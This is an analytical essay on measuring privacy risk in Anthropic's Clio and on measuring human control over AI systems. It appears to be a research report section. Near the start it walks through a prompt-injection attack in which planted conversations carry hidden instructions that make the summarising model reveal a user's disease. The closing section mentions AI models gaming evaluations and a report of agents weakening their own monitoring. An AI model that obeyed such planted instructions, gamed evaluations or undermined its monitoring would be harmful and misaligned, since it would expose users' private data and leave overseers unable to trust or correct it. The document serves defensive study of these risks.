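In August 2026 Anthropic described a pilot programme that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Outside access makes Anthropic's figures easier to check, but also gives more people a chance to exploit the system.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker could use Clio's summaries to learn someone's illness. Suppose the attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and suspects that the person has asked Claude for medical advice. The attacker starts conversations that mention the same details, so that Clio will group them with the person's conversation. The attacker's conversations also contain hidden instructions telling the model that writes the summary to reveal the disease.

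If Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49. Clio then keeps the planted group only if it adds another conversation to it, ideally the target's. The attacker searches the published summaries for one that matches the known details and reads the name of the disease.

Annamalai and colleagues tried this on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 real conversations from a public collection and synthetic medical conversations as targets. With the most vulnerable models, the attack named a disease for 65% of the targets and was almost always right. With Claude models, it named one for only 17% but was right every time. The main tests left out Clio's final privacy check. They tested automated checks of this kind separately and found them unreliable. They could also disguise the leak by making the summary look like a harmless request for a paper on covid-19 and the disease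 in question.

The attack became less effective as the number of conversations grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded with Claude models for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's reports use samples of about a million. Sampling also makes the attack harder. If Anthropic analysed 1% of all conversations, the target's conversation would have a 99% chance of being left out, and the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 conversations to get 49 into the sample.

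Anthropic told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. For the August pilot, it had outside specialists try to break the system, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider attackers among the outside researchers or their acquaintances, who might know when a study would run and what it would cover. Nobody has demonstrated the attack on the live system, but wider access would make it more practical.

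Simpler defences also reduce how much can be published. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in 3,000 synthetic conversations. Summaries that quoted users leaked some of this text in 50 of the 52 groups that contained it. The leaks stopped when Mehta published only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. This result overstates how well the defence works, because the filter included patterns designed to match the planted text. The defence also reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

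Dropping small groups makes a new harm harder to detect, because a new and risky use of AI is likely to begin with a few customers. Anthropic acknowledges that its agent study cannot show tasks that only a few customers perform.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions and on groups being large enough. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical guarantee that one conversation can have only a small effect on what anyone publishes. For any possible result, it requires that

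P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Including a conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1.

Differential privacy would block the attack on medical conversations. Without the target's conversation, Clio would almost never publish a summary linking those personal details to that disease, so under differential privacy it would almost never publish one with the conversation either.

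Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply such a guarantee to Clio because its summaries are free text. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that provides the guarantee by releasing only keywords that several conversations share. But keywords lose detail that matters for measuring delegation. Conversations grouped under "invoice", "approve" and "email" might come from people asking how to word an approval, or from agents approving invoices by themselves.

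Counts are easier to protect, because the company can add random noise to them. In a standard method, the typical size of the noise is

√2 × c / ε

where c is the largest number of conversations that one person can contribute. If c is 100 and ε is 1, the noise is about 141 conversations. In a sample of a million with 320,000 directive conversations, that changes the directive share by only about 0.014 percentage points.

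Each additional report weakens the privacy protection, because someone could combine the reports. If 20 reports share a total ε of 1, each gets 0.05, and the noise grows to about 2,800 conversations, or 0.28 percentage points. This is still small compared with the seven-point fall in directive conversations between August and November 2025. A company could therefore publish the overall level of delegation for years with a formal privacy guarantee and lose little accuracy.

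Counts of rare uses would be much less accurate. Even in a single report, noise of 141 would be more than twice the count for a use that appeared in only 60 conversations. The limit of 100 conversations per person would also remove part of the record of the heaviest users, who may delegate the most.

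## Measuring human control over AI-run systems

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating AI adoption as a measure of lost control, because people who hand work to an AI system may end up with more control over their lives. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might simply be getting more done. Usage telemetry would record the same rise in delegation whether people had gained or lost control.

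For example, Benjamin Boudreaux studies the erosion of human agency for the research organisation RAND, and he says in its *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations.

The LessWrong post also describes the opposite mistake. Suppose an AI system gives someone a remote control for the universe but does not explain the buttons. That person can change almost anything but has little practical control, because practical human control includes understanding what a system does as well as being able to change or reverse it.

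A measure also has to specify whose control it covers, and over what. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that one group can gain control while another loses it. For example, if a shop owner lets an AI system set prices, the owner no longer controls each price but may control profits better. The sales manager who used to set the prices may have lost control over both prices and profits.

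### Counting the groups that can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose counting who has the power to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is a group that can determine the outcome if its members agree. It is minimal if the loss of any one member would end that power.

Take an invented committee of five that decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle the matter, and there are 10 ways to choose three from five, so the committee has 10 minimal decisive coalitions. Replacing people with AI systems changes who belongs to them:

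| Seats held by AI | All-human groups | Mixed groups | All-AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

In a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, any three members can pass a decision. If all five are people, there are 10 such groups of three. Replacing one person with an AI system removes six of these all-human groups, although people still have four of the five votes. Once AI systems hold three seats, they have a majority and people can no longer pass any decision by themselves.

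Moon and Boudreaux also track the size of the groups and how decisive power is distributed among them. These measures matter when people leave a committee and nobody replaces them. If the five people become three, any two can decide. Every decisive group is still human, but fewer people have a say.

In their model, the loss of agency ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. But the number of minimal coalitions is not enough to identify this state as harmful, because a five-person committee that requires unanimity also has only one, made up of all five members.

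The count covers only formal power. It would overstate an AI system's control if the system held a seat but always voted as a person instructed, and understate it if people held all five seats but always accepted the system's recommendation.

It can also miss an AI system that chooses the options. Suppose the five people award a grant, but an AI system first cuts 40 applications to three. All 10 decisive groups still consist only of people, but the committee can choose only from the three applications the AI system kept.

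Someone without a vote can sometimes pick the winner by setting the order of the votes, even if the committee sees every option. Suppose two members prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to A to B. A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. If the committee votes on two options and then compares the winner with the third, C wins when the first vote is between A and B, A wins when it is between B and C, and B wins when it is between A and C.

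Moon and Boudreaux treat this as a separate pathway, which they call AI agenda control, and recommend developing tests for it. Boudreaux describes it as practically invisible, because people do not know about the options an AI system left out. One possible test is to show decision-makers a random sample of the rejected options. For example, an AI system might reject 900 of 1,000 job applicants. If recruiters review a random 100 of those 900 without knowing they were rejected, and choose 10 to interview, the system has probably excluded about 90 applicants the recruiters would have interviewed. This test requires the employer to keep the rejected applications.

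### Planting errors to test the overseers

The LessWrong post suggests testing whether human overseers are rubber-stamping an AI system's decisions by sending them examples they ought to flag. Researchers have run similar tests in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% and 46% of the time, so experience protected them only partly.

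Airports have tested their staff this way for years. Software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Undercover testers also try to carry real objects through. In 2015 American news media reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through security in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners do not necessarily miss 95% of all weapons, because the testers knew the system and could look for its weak points. But routine figures on confiscated items could not have revealed the problem, since nobody counts the weapons that get through.

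How often the errors appear also affects the result. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. A test with many planted errors may therefore make overseers look more alert than they are in ordinary work. And as an AI system becomes more accurate, its overseers may miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

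A test that keeps planted errors rare needs many ordinary cases. Suppose the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 75% between one year's test and the next. With the same threshold of two standard errors used for trends, each test would need about 1,500 planted errors to have a 90% chance of detecting the fall. If one case in a hundred contained a planted error, each test would need 150,000 cases. A single office could rarely manage this, but many offices using the same test could pool their results.

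Catching an error is also only part of correcting it. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that planted errors tend to represent the failures that testers expect, and that an institution may respond slowly or avoid responding because it fears liability. A better test would follow each planted error until someone corrected it, with testers ready to step in before it harmed anyone.

### Skill after reliance on AI

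Overseers can catch mistakes only if they still know how to do the work. The best-known evidence that this knowledge can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. They examined only procedures that doctors performed without the system, in the three months before and after its introduction.

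Doctors found at least one such growth in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be worrying if a few months with the system had made them worse.

The study did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so something besides AI use could have affected the results. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI, pointed out that the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths even without losing any skill. The patients could also have differed between the two periods. A stronger study would randomly choose which doctors get the AI system first and regularly test all of them without AI, using the same set of recorded procedures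 as a calibration standard.

Losing a skill does not always mean losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and do not count this as disempowerment. For human control over an AI-run system, the skills that matter most are those people need to notice when it fails or to manage without it. A ship's officer does not need to navigate by the stars on most voyages, but may badly need to if the GPS signal is wrong and nothing else on board would reveal the error.

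### Overrides, appeals and drills

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is. Time is the easiest of these to measure. An employee who approves 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, whatever the employer's policy on human review.

An override rate is harder to interpret. If reviewers override only wrong recommendations, the rate equals the AI system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch half its errors, so they override 5% of recommendations. If the rate later drops to 1%, the system may be wrong only 2% of the time, with reviewers still catching half its errors, or it may still be wrong 10% of the time, with reviewers catching only a tenth of them.

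Planting errors can separate these explanations because it gives a direct estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers still catch half the planted errors, the low override rate is good news. The estimate is valid only if planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones.

Appeals come from the people a decision affects, so they can reveal mistakes that an organisation's own reviewers miss. But someone who does not know that an AI system made the decision, or who finds the procedure exhausting, may never appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 benefit claims, 100 people appeal and 50 win. The agency could learn almost nothing about the other 9,900 refusals from that 50% success rate. If independent officials reviewed a random 200 of those refusals and found 20 to be wrong, they could estimate that about 990 of the 9,900 were wrongful. The agency would also need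 to record whether the people who won received their money, and how long it took.

These procedures may weaken along with the skills they depend on. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that auditing requires expertise, that challenging a decision requires institutional standing, and that both become scarce as institutions delegate more. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with them. Those time ranges follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about when this would happen. Sahoo's argument implies that an appeals office could formally exist for years after its staff had lost the ability to overturn difficult decisions.

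Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A direct test would be a drill in which the organisation switches off the AI system for a day and has people do the work. It would record how long they took to start, how many cases they completed and how many they got wrong. If staff completed 400 cases in the first year's drill and 250 in the third year's, the organisation would have become more dependent on the system. Staff cuts could cause the same fall as fading skill, so the organisation would also need figures per employee.

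Being able to stop a system gives people much weaker control than being able to run things without it. A hospital that can turn off its scheduling system in a second still depends on it if no one on staff can arrange the next day's operations. Drills that test this ability cost money and can be dangerous, so some organisations would have to run them on copies of old cases. If managers know the date in advance, they can bring in their best people, which would make the organisation look better prepared than it is.

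### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In the largest study so far, Sharma and three co-authors, two from outside Anthropic, looked for loss of control in individual conversations. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, and considered people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements were not really their own, or their actions went against their values.

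A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical requests. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For distorted beliefs, an example of "severe" would be Claude confirming someone's delusion about a government plot. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

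| Type of potential harm | Severe cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Claude confirms a claim of persecution |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | A user relies on Claude to say what is right and wrong |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | A user sends a series of romantic messages that Claude has written |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of conversations about software. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severely distorted beliefs would imply about 76,000 such conversations.

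The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

The rates depend heavily on the classifier. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. Severe cases are also so rare that even a low rate of false alarms matters. The study found about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs. If the classifier had wrongly given that rating to one conversation in every 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes.

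People's own judgements are not a reliable substitute. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. The thumbs-up rate fell below average when people seemed to have acted on the advice or adopted Claude's value judgements. But those who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A satisfaction survey could therefore miss the people whose beliefs had changed most.

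Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common among conversations that users had rated. Anthropic does not know why. Better models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so people sent fewer complaints. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If the complaints fall to 100 and nothing else changes, the worrying share rises from 2% to nearly 3%.

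The researchers had to use rated conversations for the trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether the same person was gradually relying more on Claude. Even a rate of zero would not rule out the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence over economies and states. Institutions could stop responding to people even if everyone still thought clearly and acted on their own values.

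### The case against a gradual loss

Some critics doubt that a loss of control would be gradual, or that society would let it continue. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kulveit's include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that slows it. In these scenarios, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used. Workers and voters might organise against AI, governments might take different paths, and individuals might resist simply because they felt pressured. Jedlička expects trends to split, reverse or change suddenly, and thinks that anticipating advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

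This is a good reason not to assume that delegation will keep rising, but a weaker reason to expect people to respond in time, because they need to notice a harm before they can oppose it. Governments restricted leaded petrol and CFCs only after researchers had measured lead in people and predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. If people would have to oppose a gradual loss of control to stop it, they may first need a kind of record that nobody keeps yet.

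Another objection is that some humans would stay in charge, but far fewer than now. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought the dynamics it describes were more likely to concentrate power among some humans, or in plainly misaligned AI systems, than to disempower everyone. The measures would need to distinguish these outcomes. If three executives used AI to replace a department of 300, every decisive group could still be human, and the executives might pass every drill. A record of "human involvement" alone would not show that 300 people had been replaced.

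Chin and colleagues also argue that people were losing control long before advanced AI. Officials rubber-stamped one another's decisions, which citizens struggled to appeal. Anyone who compared an AI-run office with an ideal human one would blame AI for some of these older failures.

### What monitoring still lacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after their release, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners lack trusted standards, agreed baselines and good ways to share information. Participants were unsure what to measure, who should measure it and who would act on the results. Tracking a system over many years requires extra logging and patience, and few organisations have a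 reason to fund it.

Incident reports do not fill the gap. Rao and colleagues cite a question from another paper about how such reports could capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level", a description that fits diffuse harms almost exactly. The NIST report surveys the views of practitioners and researchers, so it does not show how large the unmeasured harms are. It also leaves out societal indicators and broader economic trends, where a gradual loss of control would probably be easiest to see.

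To build a useful record, researchers would need a baseline soon, while many offices, hospitals and courts still do some of their work without AI. They could plant the same errors and run the same drills in those places before and after they adopt AI. They should also test purely human work, since reviewers may approve their colleagues' mistakes without checking properly. If reviewers catch 60% of errors in human work and 55% in similar AI work, most of their failure to catch errors is not specific to AI.

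The definitions would have to stay fixed, or the old and new versions would have to be used together for a time whenever they changed. "A human was involved" could mean that someone made the decision, read a summary or clicked a button. Whoever kept the record would need to choose one meaning in advance.

A second instrument would help separate real changes from measurement errors. Another research group could rate the same conversations with a different model, and people could rate a random sample by hand. But two classifiers trained on similar data might make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between a classifier and a drill.

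### Raw records, archives and money

Privacy concerns, some of them legal, keep outside researchers from a company's original records. Rao and colleagues point out that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that companies have promised their business customers privacy. One compromise is to let researchers work inside a secure facility, where they can run their own classifiers on the records but take away only totals.

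The law currently gives outside researchers little help. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the European Union's AI Act requires serious-incident reports and continued monitoring of high-risk systems after they reach the market. The Act also requires companies to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Regulators can ask to see the logs, but outside researchers have no general right to them under the Act. The EU's Digital Services Act does let approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, which could be a model for AI records.

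Six months of logs is enough to investigate an accident but far too little to show a trend. With people's consent, an archive could preserve a small, encrypted random sample of conversations and decisions for decades, as museums preserved the eggs and feathers. It should also keep the classifiers so that later researchers can compare them with new ones. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, but that matters less for a trend if the difference stays about the same. Without the archive, researchers in 2040 who thought of a better definition of control would have no data from 2026 to apply it to.

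The companies being measured should not control the funding either. Rao and colleagues report that companies have little incentive to share unfavourable information and that much of what researchers need is proprietary. Kehoe's laboratory shows the risk of relying on industry money, but government funding can also fail, as the troubles of the Mauna Loa record and the American blood survey show. A record meant to last for decades would be safer with several sources of funding, including some outside the country where most of the companies are.

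### When a measure becomes a target

Companies and AI systems, unlike carbon dioxide, can behave differently when someone measures them. An article in Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. The article warns that AI models can learn to do well on evaluations without anyone instructing them to, and without becoming safer.

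Measures of human control would be easy to satisfy without exercising real control. If a regulator required reviewers to override 5% of an AI system's recommendations, the reviewers could meet the quota by rejecting harmless ones. Moon and Boudreaux suggest considering minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, but a company could meet such a rule by adding a person who always agrees with the AI system.

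The article recommends using several evaluators with different incentives, having independent reviewers check whether each measure still works, and letting measures expire unless someone revalidates them. Expiry dates conflict with the need for a long, unchanging record, but running old and new measures together for a few years would make the conflict manageable. It would also help to keep some measures out of regulation, so that nobody gains by manipulating them, and to keep planted errors secret until after each test.

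The record would also have to be kept where the AI systems it covers can't alter it. ABC News reported in October 2026 that AI agents had already weakened their own monitoring. Drills and paper samples are slower than automatic logs, but they would be harder for an agent with access to a company's computers to alter.
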